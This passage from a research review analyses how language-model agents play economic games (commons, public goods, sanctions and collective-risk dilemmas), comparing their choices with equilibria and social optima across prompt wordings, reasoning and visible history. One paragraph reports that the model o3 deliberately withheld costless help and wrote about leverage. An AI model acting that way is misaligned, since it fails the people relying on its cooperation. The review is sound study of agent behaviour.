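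Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. Choosing B protects only other people who choose B and never improves the chooser's own chances. The experiment therefore shows that wording can move models from one equilibrium choice to another, but not that this makes the group better off. The models also answered individually, so no group had to coordinate.

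### Suggested numbers in a commons game

Prompt wording can also make agents appear to play a Nash equilibrium. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used the four-player commons game from the start of this report, with a resource of 92 tokens instead of 1. Each player can take up to 30 tokens. Each takes 18.4 in the Nash equilibrium and 11.5 at the social optimum. The prompt included a table of group rewards but no personas.

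The researchers then added a line with a pre-filled number and measured how likely each of seven models was to choose it. When the number was 18, the whole number closest to the equilibrium, and they told the model it could change the number, GPT-5.4 chose 18 with a probability of 96%. When they instead told it to select whatever number it preferred, the probability fell to 18%. The same change in wording lowered the probability from 99% to zero for Llama-3.3-70B but raised it from 73% to 96% for GPT-5.4 nano. The payoffs were the same throughout, so choosing 18 does not by itself show that a model worked out the equilibrium.

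Some models also followed a suggestion of 26. GPT-5.1 chose it with a probability of at least 92% under all four wordings the researchers tried. If all four players took 26, they would overuse the resource and each would lose 7.8. Taking 26 is the best reply if the other three take 40 between them, slightly more than they would at the optimum, so the choice is not dominated, although Montero-Porras and colleagues call it indefensible because it matches no benchmark. Still, a model that takes 26 only when the prompt suggests it is probably following the suggestion.

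Pre-filled suggestions also influence people. In a matching experiment, volunteers given no suggestion took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round. A suggestion of 11 lowered that average by 1.5 tokens, compared with 5.5 for the models, and a suggestion of 23 raised it by 5.4, compared with 3.3 for the models.

### Reasoning and similarity

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-round public goods game with groups of four and a doubled pot, in which contributing is a dominated action. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20 of 100. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 100 trials and its "thinking" version in 2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count fell only from 99 to 93.

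More reasoning may help a model recognise the dominated action, but it can also introduce a new goal. For example, GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and one sequence ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. The neutral prompt in the four-role experiment raises a similar problem because it also specifies what agents should reason about.

Information about the other players can have the opposite effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar they were to the other players, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where newer models otherwise defect, six of nine models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%. It was much harder to get agents to cooperate in a public goods game with more than two players.

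Kundu and colleagues model this behaviour by supposing that an agent who considers changing its action expects each other player to make the same change with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the four-player game with a doubled pot, a player who contributes a coin loses half a coin from its own contribution but expects to gain 1.5*b* coins from the others' matching contributions. Contributing therefore raises its expected payoff if *b* exceeds one third. This threshold is zero for two players and rises with group size, approaching one half in very large groups. The agents often mentioned their own payoff in their explanations and seldom the group's welfare, so their cooperation may have come from such calculations rather than from concern for others.

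### How far the effects of wording extend

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour under some wordings predicts its behaviour under another. They worded each of seven economic tasks, including a public goods game, in many ways without changing the payoffs. For each task, they fitted a statistical model that predicted choices from the payoffs alone, then applied it to a wording they had left out. It often predicted worse than a statistical model fitted to that wording. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this gap on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent across wordings.

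Some rewordings have little effect, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers recast a repeated public goods game as a community project and called contributions "investments". Llama-3.3-70B remained highly cooperative, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to defect. Unlike the personas in the four-role experiment, the new story gave the players no conflicting motives.

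## Repeated public goods experiments

In a public goods game, contributing is a dominated action in a single round but can be part of an equilibrium when the same players meet again. Several researchers use the same three-player version, in which each player either contributes or keeps 1 point and the multiplier is 1.5. If *k* players contribute, each contributor earns 0.5*k* and each free-rider earns 1 + 0.5*k*.

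| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

Whatever the other two players do, a player who stops contributing gains 0.5 and lowers each of their payoffs by 0.5. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is therefore for no one to contribute.

When each round is followed by another with probability δ, players can again threaten to stop contributing for good if anyone fails to contribute. In this game, the threat makes universal contribution an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5, and players only need to see the previous round to carry it out. Universal free-riding is an equilibrium whether or not players can see earlier rounds, and it is the only one if they can't.

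### The single-round baseline

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the public goods game and three others: the prisoner's dilemma; the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one with the lower price earns more; and the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In all four games, everyone gains from mutual cooperation, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

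The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every possible combination of them played three times, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points, with neutral labels in place of the names of the games and moves.

In a single round, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The average payoff in the public goods game was 1.017. Each contribution adds 0.5 to the group's total, so this average implies a contribution rate of about 3%, as we would expect if GPT-4o contributed 20% of the time and the others never did.

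These groups thus played the Nash equilibrium, unlike the agents with personas, which almost never reached one when it required selfish choices. Even GPT-4o's contributions may not have been attempts to cooperate. In some of its explanations, it correctly identified the dominant action but still chose at random to remain unpredictable.

### How four mechanisms change the equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game:

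- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a stated probability of 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, agents meet new co-players each round and see a record of their recent play. A fuller version also shows how those co-players' earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, an agent may delegate its move to a mediator that follows a publicly known rule.
- Under contracts, players can agree to payments that depend on their moves.

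For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a rule or a contract, the agents vote, and they play under the winning proposal.

Under the paper's Theorem 1, if every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism creates an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round, and the reputation result also requires the fuller history. These equilibria are subgame perfect, so the strategies remain best responses after any sequence of moves.

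The proof gives a strategy for each mechanism. For repetition, it uses the threat described above. With δ at 0.8, a player who free-rides in the three-player game gains 0.5 immediately and loses an expected 2 later. For reputation, each player begins in good standing and loses it by free-riding on others in good standing. Players contribute only when all their co-players are in good standing. The fuller history matters because a player who refused to contribute alongside a known free-rider should not lose its standing.

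A mediator can contribute for all three players if they all delegate, and free-ride for those who delegate if anyone refuses. When the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. A contract can change the incentives more directly, for example by letting each contributor collect 0.3 from each of the other two players. Contributing still costs 0.5 but now brings in 0.6, so free-riding becomes the dominated action. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player earns 1.5, while a lone free-rider earns 1.4 instead of 2.

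Agents that care only about their own points can therefore cooperate in a Nash equilibrium under these mechanisms. They may still fail to cooperate because, as with the folk theorem, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If there is a contract, everyone rejects it in that equilibrium.

### What the agents did under each mechanism

The table shows the average payoff in the public goods game and the contribution rate it implies. The last column averages all four games, on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation.

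| Mechanism | Average payoff | Implied contribution rate | Share of possible gain, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 1.017 | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 1.166 | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, co-players' own history | 1.086 | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 1.051 | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 1.237 | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 1.438 | 88% | 80% |

Contracts worked best in the public goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the other players did. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator.

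Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it achieved 77% of the possible gain. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate. A third player also makes cooperation more fragile, since one free-rider can end it for the other two.

Some of the reputation results do not fit the theory. The fuller history that the proof requires was associated with less cooperation. Agents were also less likely to cooperate with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record, which the good-standing rule does not justify. In prisoner's dilemma tests with reputation, cooperation tended to be higher when future rounds were less likely, although this should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

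In the repeated game, changing the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. This is consistent with equilibrium play because cooperation is an equilibrium of this prisoner's dilemma whenever that chance is at least 0.5.

### Selection by payoff

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models with higher payoffs gained share from the rest.

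Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average payoff in the public goods game to 1.000, because a free-rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group. With a mechanism, selection raised the average to 1.497 under repetition, 1.500 under mediation and 1.498 under contracts, which implies nearly universal contribution.

A simple example shows how selection can raise contributions so much when the game is repeated. Suppose three of the six models sustain contributions, but only in groups made up entirely of those three. Initially, one group in eight qualifies. Once the three models make up 90% of the population, 73% of groups do. In the actual results, Claude and both versions of Gemini would earn at least 1.49 against the final population, compared with 1.29 for GPT-5.2 and 1.24 for Qwen3-30B. Free-riding was no longer advantageous because few of the remaining agents would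 keep contributing alongside a free-rider.

The researchers calculated this process from the payoffs that fixed models had already earned against each other, so the models did not learn during it. A different starting mix might have led to universal free-riding, which is still an equilibrium. The researchers could not do the calculation for reputation because players changed partners every round.

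### Groups with and without sanctions

When people play repeated public goods games, contributions tend to start fairly high and then decline. Fehr and Gächter (2000) showed that letting players pay to punish each other can counter this decline. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let volunteers choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Volunteers who had at first preferred the group without sanctions increasingly moved to the other.

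*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts this design for seven copies of one model playing 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of the two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies a group's contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally among its members. Agents also receive a second 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or sanctions.

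In a single round with a fixed group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 to its contributor, and giving sanctions has a cost but no benefit for the player who gives them, so the equilibrium is to do neither. But agents also choose their group, and by the formula in the prompt, an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. If all seven free-rode in the same group, one could move to the empty group, contribute everything and earn 52. Unless the program treated lone members differently, universal free-riding is therefore not an equilibrium of the whole design, although the researchers describe it as one. The printed prompts also mention no final round, so agents could have used threats to sustain contributions.

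| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
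| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four rows list ordinary models, and the other five list reasoning models. The researchers ran each configuration five times, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they ran once because of the cost.

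Agents that contributed more did not always earn more. Rewards move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys four tokens. Without punishment, high-effort o3-mini's contributions would have earned it about 47.5 tokens per round, but it earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama-3.3-70B but earned more because it almost never punished.

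The researchers sorted the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time. The ordinary models cooperated more and more, while o1-mini increasingly defected. Low- and medium-effort o3-mini contributed roughly the same amount throughout, often 10 tokens, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection.

The human volunteers contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's 18.7, but they gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. The threat of punishment probably does not explain Llama's contributions, since the model still gave about 94% of its tokens in single runs where the researchers weakened the punishment or changed the multiplier to 1.2 or 2.5. Similar contributions by people and models may therefore have different causes.

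### How much history agents can see

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many earlier rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80. Three copies of the same model played the three-player game above for up to 500 rounds. The prompt specified a 99% chance of another round and included an instruction to maximise long-run payoff. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, each with and without written reasoning before its move, and also had pairs of agents play the other three games from *CoopEval*.

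| Contribution rate (%) | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 | 0, no reasoning | 80, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 34 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 0 | 74 | 75 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4 | 90 | 83 | 63 | 46 | 100 | 70 |
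| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 47 | 44 | 20 | 5 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

When models reasoned in writing but saw no history, every model except Mistral-7B contributed at most 11% of the time, close to universal free-riding, the only equilibrium in that setting. Most of them contributed much more when they could see one round. As the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, contributions fell for five of the seven models. Theory does not explain this decline, because universal contribution is an equilibrium whenever agents can see at least one round. Universal free-riding is also still an equilibrium, and the GPT-OSS models moved towards it even though it was worse for all of them.

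Liu and colleagues use the term "memory curse" for a decline in cooperation when agents can see more past rounds, and they count it in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The count includes some small declines, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game, from 38% cooperation with two visible rounds to 35% with 80.

The researchers think cooperation declined because the record of past defections draws agents' attention away from future gains. If an agent refuses to contribute whenever it can see any free-riding in its history, a single lapse stops it from contributing for two rounds if it sees two rounds of history, but for 80 if it sees 80. Its retaliation also adds more lapses to the record. When the researchers mixed agents with different history lengths, those that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than their partners that saw only two.

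To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, the researchers changed the record in the trust game. Agents still saw 80 rounds, but 78 of them were invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so prompt length cannot be the main cause of the decline. This does not show that agents overreacted to the real record, because cooperating with a partner that has apparently cooperated 78 times may be sensible.

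The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Its contribution rate with 80 visible rounds rose from 50% to almost 100%, and its cooperation in the three other games rose by 15 to 79 percentage points. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not for the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating instead of a new way of thinking about the future. Its improvement in games with different labels for the moves shows that it did not just memorise a label, but does not rule out such a general habit.

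### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Written reasoning lowers contributions in some models. With no visible history, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B contributed every time when they answered directly, but less than 5% of the time when they reasoned first. Li and Shirado found a similar drop in a single-round experiment with GPT-4o. Such comparisons within one model are stronger evidence than the gap between o1-mini and Llama in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, because those two models differ in much more than reasoning.

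The effect is not universal, though. With 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 as its reasoning effort increased, although the last figure comes from a single run. In the repeated public goods game in *CoopEval*, reasoning made little difference to Gemini's payoff, which was 1.157 with reasoning and 1.198 without it.

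Reasoning may lower contributions in part because it helps models find the selfish best choice. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed only 3% of the time when nobody could react to its move but every time when one earlier round was visible. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models always cooperated in the harmony game, where cooperation is also the selfish best choice, while models without reasoning did not. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. Kundu and colleagues, whose theory predicts cooperation between sufficiently similar agents, also found that agents followed the theory more closely with greater reasoning effort.

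This explanation does not cover every case. The GPT-OSS models stopped contributing in a game where they expected many more rounds and could have earned more by continuing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping others. The reasoning model o3 still withheld help deliberately and often wrote about leverage and bargaining, whereas GPT-4.1-mini did badly because it lacked the necessary skill.

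The agents' explanations are limited evidence about why they cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, both the increasingly cooperative agents and the increasingly defecting ones mentioned maximising their payoff in about 94% of their explanations for choosing a group. The cooperative agents argued for fostering cooperation in 92% of their explanations for their contributions, compared with 28% for the defecting agents. But *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that a model can change its behaviour in response to a fact about the other party without clearly mentioning that fact in its reasoning. Word counts like those in *The Memory Curse* are therefore weaker evidence than experiments that change what agents see.

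Differences between the prompts explain some of the conflict. *CoopEval* told agents to maximise their own points, and even the models without reasoning free-rode in a single-round game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave agents no goal, so the ordinary models may have contributed because they assumed the goal was to cooperate. The language of the prompt may matter too. In the ten-round public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and then declined, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

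*Corrupted by Reasoning* and *The Memory Curse* used groups made up of copies of one model, while *CoopEval* mixed models. Affonso found that most models cooperate with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less, so the first two experiments may overestimate cooperation in mixed groups. None of the three varied the agents' goal together with reasoning and visible history, so it is unclear how much of the free-riding by reasoning models would persist if the prompt asked them to maximise the group's payoff.

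## Collective-risk experiments with known equilibria

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group that falls short of its target may lose everything, so a selfish player can gain by contributing even without threats, unlike in a public goods game. Whether the player gains depends on the size of the risk, so an experimenter can change the equilibria by changing that one number in the prompt.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, did this with five models from different companies: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it holds less, all six lose what they have left with probability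 *p*. Contributions are never refunded.

### The equilibria at each level of risk

A player who contributes *x* in total keeps 40 − *x* if the group reaches 120, and (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) on average if it does not. For any *p* below 1, there are three cases to check:

- **The pool falls short of 120.** Anyone who contributed would have done better to contribute nothing, since the group misses the target either way. The only possible equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. That is an equilibrium at every such risk, because a single player can add at most 40 units.
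- **The pool exceeds 120.** All contributions are even, so the pool holds at least 122, and any contributor could have saved 2 units without missing the target. No such outcome is an equilibrium.
- **The pool is exactly 120.** A player who gives less makes the group miss the target, so the best way to deviate is to contribute nothing and keep 40(1 − *p*) on average. The player has no reason to do this if 40 − *x* is at least 40(1 − *p*), which means that *x* is at most 40*p*.

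So in equilibrium, either nobody contributes or the group reaches exactly 120, with no one contributing more than 40*p*. The six players must contribute 20 each on average to reach 120, so they can do this in equilibrium only if *p* is at least 0.5. Their contributions can be unequal. At *p* = 0.9 the limit is 36, so three players could contribute 36 each, a fourth 12 and the other two nothing.

The social optimum changes at the same point. A group that contributes exactly 120 units keeps the other 120 for certain, while a group that contributes nothing keeps 240(1 − *p*) on average.

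| Risk *p* | Each earns if nobody contributes | Each earns at the fair share of 20 | Is the fair share an equilibrium? | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | No | Nobody contributes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Yes | Either |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | Yes | Exactly 120 |

When every member contributes the fair share, the group is cooperating, and it is also playing a Nash equilibrium if the probability of loss is above 0.5. When the probability is below 0.5, these contributions are not an equilibrium and leave the group worse off than if nobody had contributed.

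Playing over ten rounds does not add equilibrium outcomes, unlike in the repeated public goods game. A player who never contributes keeps at least 40(1 − *p*) on average, however the others react, so no threat can make anyone pay more than 40*p*. Huynh and colleagues prove that the ten-round game has the same equilibrium totals as the one-round game if players do not randomise. They do not examine whether players would still want to follow the equilibrium strategies after an unexpected move.

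### Human groups

Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, with volunteers playing for real money. Each person started with €40, and a group that raised €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018). Groups reached the target in half of the games at *p* = 0.9 and in none at *p* = 0.1.

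At a risk of 0.1, the target is not worth reaching, so missing it is not in itself a failure. The results at 0.9 are less favourable than the success rate suggests. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note that contributions rose when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target. A near miss leaves members worse off than if nobody had contributed, since members of a group that stops at 118 when *p* is 0.9 keep about 2 units each on average, instead of 4.

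### What copies of one model did

In the self-play experiment, six copies of a model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The last three columns of the table cover all 110 games. The attainable payoff, 25.5 across the 11 levels, is what each player would earn on average at the social optimum.

| Model | Paid per player, *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 | Reached 120 | Average payoff | Attainable payoff lost |
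|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

Every model except Grok paid close to the fair share at every positive risk. Gemini was the most consistent, with 99.7% of its players paying exactly 2 in all ten rounds. Its Nash attainment therefore rises from close to zero below *p* = 0.5 to close to 100% at *p* = 0.5 and above, although its behaviour does not change.

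Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini lost 21% of the attainable payoff and Grok lost 80%. Almost all of Gemini's loss came from contributing to reach the target when the risk was below 0.5. Grok's groups reached the target of 120 in round 7 on average, and each player then contributed another 13 units that made no difference.

Qwen failed because of the last round. Its players paid 2 in 99% of their decisions in the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. The pool typically stood at 108 before that round. If every player had repeated its previous move, all 110 groups would have reached the target. Paying nothing in the last round can be a best response, since a player who expects the other five to pay nothing can raise the pool from 108 only to 112, short of the target. But Qwen's players paid nothing just as often when, given the others'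 usual contributions, their own payment would have decided whether the group reached the target.

These groups neither cooperated successfully nor played an equilibrium. At *p* = 0.9, Qwen's players kept an average of about 2.2 units each, compared with 4 in the equilibrium where nobody contributes. At risks from 0.6 to 0.9, all of Qwen's groups and 93% of Grok's earned less than they would have in that equilibrium, which is the worst of the game's equilibria.

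GPT-5.6 Luna also missed the target by paying nothing in the last round, but its choice depended on how much was in the pool. Across all games with the standard prompt, it skipped the last payment in 2% of cases when the group needed it, and in 53% when the other five could reach the target by paying 2 each. Skipping is reasonable for one player in that position, but if several copies do it at once, the group falls short. Luna's self-play groups that entered the last round ahead of schedule reached the target in 27% of games, compared with 92% for groups exactly on schedule.

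### Testing for habit

A group that contributes the fair share at *p* = 0.9 may be responding to the risk or following a fixed rule. To tell these apart, Huynh and colleagues examined situations where contributing cannot help.

When there is no risk (*p* = 0), everyone keeps their savings whether or not the group reaches the target, so contributing is a dominated action and doesn't benefit anyone else either. Every player run by Claude, Gemini, Qwen or Grok contributed anyway. Players run by Luna contributed nothing. Their behavior differed between no risk and some risk, but not between a risk of 0.1 and one of 0.9.

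Contributing is also dominated once the outcome is settled, because the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer do so. The researchers created such cases by grouping one model with five scripted partners that always contributed 0 or always contributed 4. The outcome was usually settled after round 6, and always by round 7. From then on, Claude, Gemini and Luna wasted at most about 1 unit per game. Qwen wasted 12 units with the partners that contributed 0 and 8 with those that contributed 4, while Grok wasted 11 and 16 respectively.

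The scripted games also allow an exact test for best responses, since the partners' rules are known. With partners that always pay 0 or always pay 4, the best response is to contribute nothing, whatever the risk. Other partners always paid 2 or copied the group's average, which in practice also meant always paying 2. With these partners, the best response is to contribute nothing if *p* is below 0.5 and exactly 20 if it is above.

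Only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games were exactly optimal, and in all of those the model paid 20. Every model paid something in every game. A program that always paid 2 would have been optimal in 60 of its 200 games, the same number as Gemini. The total of 186 is a harsh measure because the models did not know that their partners followed a script. A player might reasonably contribute in the first few rounds to find out whether the others would do the same. Payments after the outcome is settled are stronger evidence of mistakes, since no belief about the partners can justify them.

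The models did respond to their partners, though. When partners contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The risk, including any effect that depended on the type of partner, explained at most 5%. It would have explained half for a player that always chose the best response. Some of the responses to partners were also costly. Qwen contributed about 30 units with partners that contributed nothing, compared with 18 with partners that contributed their share, even though it could not reach the target alone.

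### Stating a selfish goal

The standard prompt described a "climate account" and stated that the group "must" reach its target, but did not specify a goal for the players, so an agent could have taken reaching the target as its task. Replacing these phrases with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk, where 245 of 300 players contributed, compared with 240 before. Huynh and colleagues then kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

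| Paid per player with the selfish goal | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk, so misunderstanding the rules does not fully explain their earlier payments there. Only Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk, as the social optimum does. But most of its players paid something at *p* = 0.1, and that money was wasted because none of those groups reached the target. The researchers tried only one wording of the goal and did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so part of the effect may come from having any explicit goal.

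The researchers also asked one player in each of 150 games which plan would give more cash on average: paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At *p* = 0.1, these three models almost always said paying nothing was better. Yet the players who gave these answers paid 20.1 units on average at *p* = 0.1 and 20.3 at *p* = 0.9. Qwen always said paying nothing was better, whatever the risk, and Grok was right less than half the time.

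This gap is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it may seem. The standard prompt used in the games did not tell players to maximise their cash, so a player could know which plan paid more and still aim for the target. The question also gave the group's outcome under each plan, whereas a player choosing a move has to predict what the others will do.

Other changes to the prompt altered how the models failed. The standard prompt hinted at an equal split twice, for example by noting that the target amounted to 2 per player per round. Without these hints, Qwen's groups reached the target in all 30 games instead of none, but each player contributed 34.8 units on average instead of 18.4, and the average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2. Under one rewording that kept the hints, Grok's contribution dropped from 35.1 to 20.6, so its excess contributions also depended on the prompt's wording.

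### Risk aversion and arithmetic

The benchmarks so far assume that players care only about their average payoff. A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, even though the gamble is worth 36 on average. Economists often describe such caution with a number γ, where a payoff of *w* has a utility of *w*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) for γ below 1. The player then prefers the certain 20 if

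γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.1, this requires a γ of at least 0.85, which Huynh and colleagues regard as strong risk aversion. For a player with a γ of 1 or more, no gain makes up for a chance of ending with nothing, so the fair share would be an equilibrium at every positive risk and flat contributions would be sensible.

Risk aversion could therefore explain Luna's contributions under the standard prompt, and those of Claude and Gemini with the selfish goal. It cannot explain contributions at zero risk or after the outcome is settled. Extreme caution also does not fit Luna's play with the selfish goal, when it contributed only 7.7 at *p* = 0.1.

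Some models may also have lost count. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the total, so a player who added them up wrongly might have kept contributing after the pool reached 120. At least one model, Claude, could usually add them correctly. In self-play, 89% of its players contributed nothing in the last round if the pool had already reached the target, compared with 12% if it had not. Arithmetic errors also cannot explain contributions at zero risk, where the total is irrelevant. Grok contributed 36.7 at zero risk even with the selfish goal.

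In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) used a prompt that did show the running total. They tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in groups of ten. Players received 10 units in each of ten rounds, the target was 100, and *p* was 0.5. The fair share is therefore 1 unit per player per round, although the paper gives it as about 1.25.

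Some of the larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, contributed 1.0 to 2.1 per round, while small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B contributed 8.7 to 9.8. At the small models' rate, players keep 2 to 13 of their 100 units. They would keep 90 if everyone contributed the fair share, and 50 on average if nobody contributed. Huynh and colleagues tested different models, but this result shows that severe overcontribution can occur even when players don't have to do the addition.

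Kumar and colleagues treat contributing nothing as the Nash outcome and contributing the fair share as the social optimum, and score models by where they fall between the two. But in this game contributing the fair share is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who withheld it would trade a certain 90 for an average of 50. A score near the social optimum therefore does not mean a model has departed from equilibrium play.

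### Mixed groups

In an equilibrium that reaches the target, the pool equals exactly 120, which leaves no margin for error. To see how this affects groups of different models, Huynh and colleagues paired each model with every other, using one to five players of each, at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Five players of this model | Reached 120 with a sixth copy | Reached 120 with one Qwen3-235B player |
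|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% |

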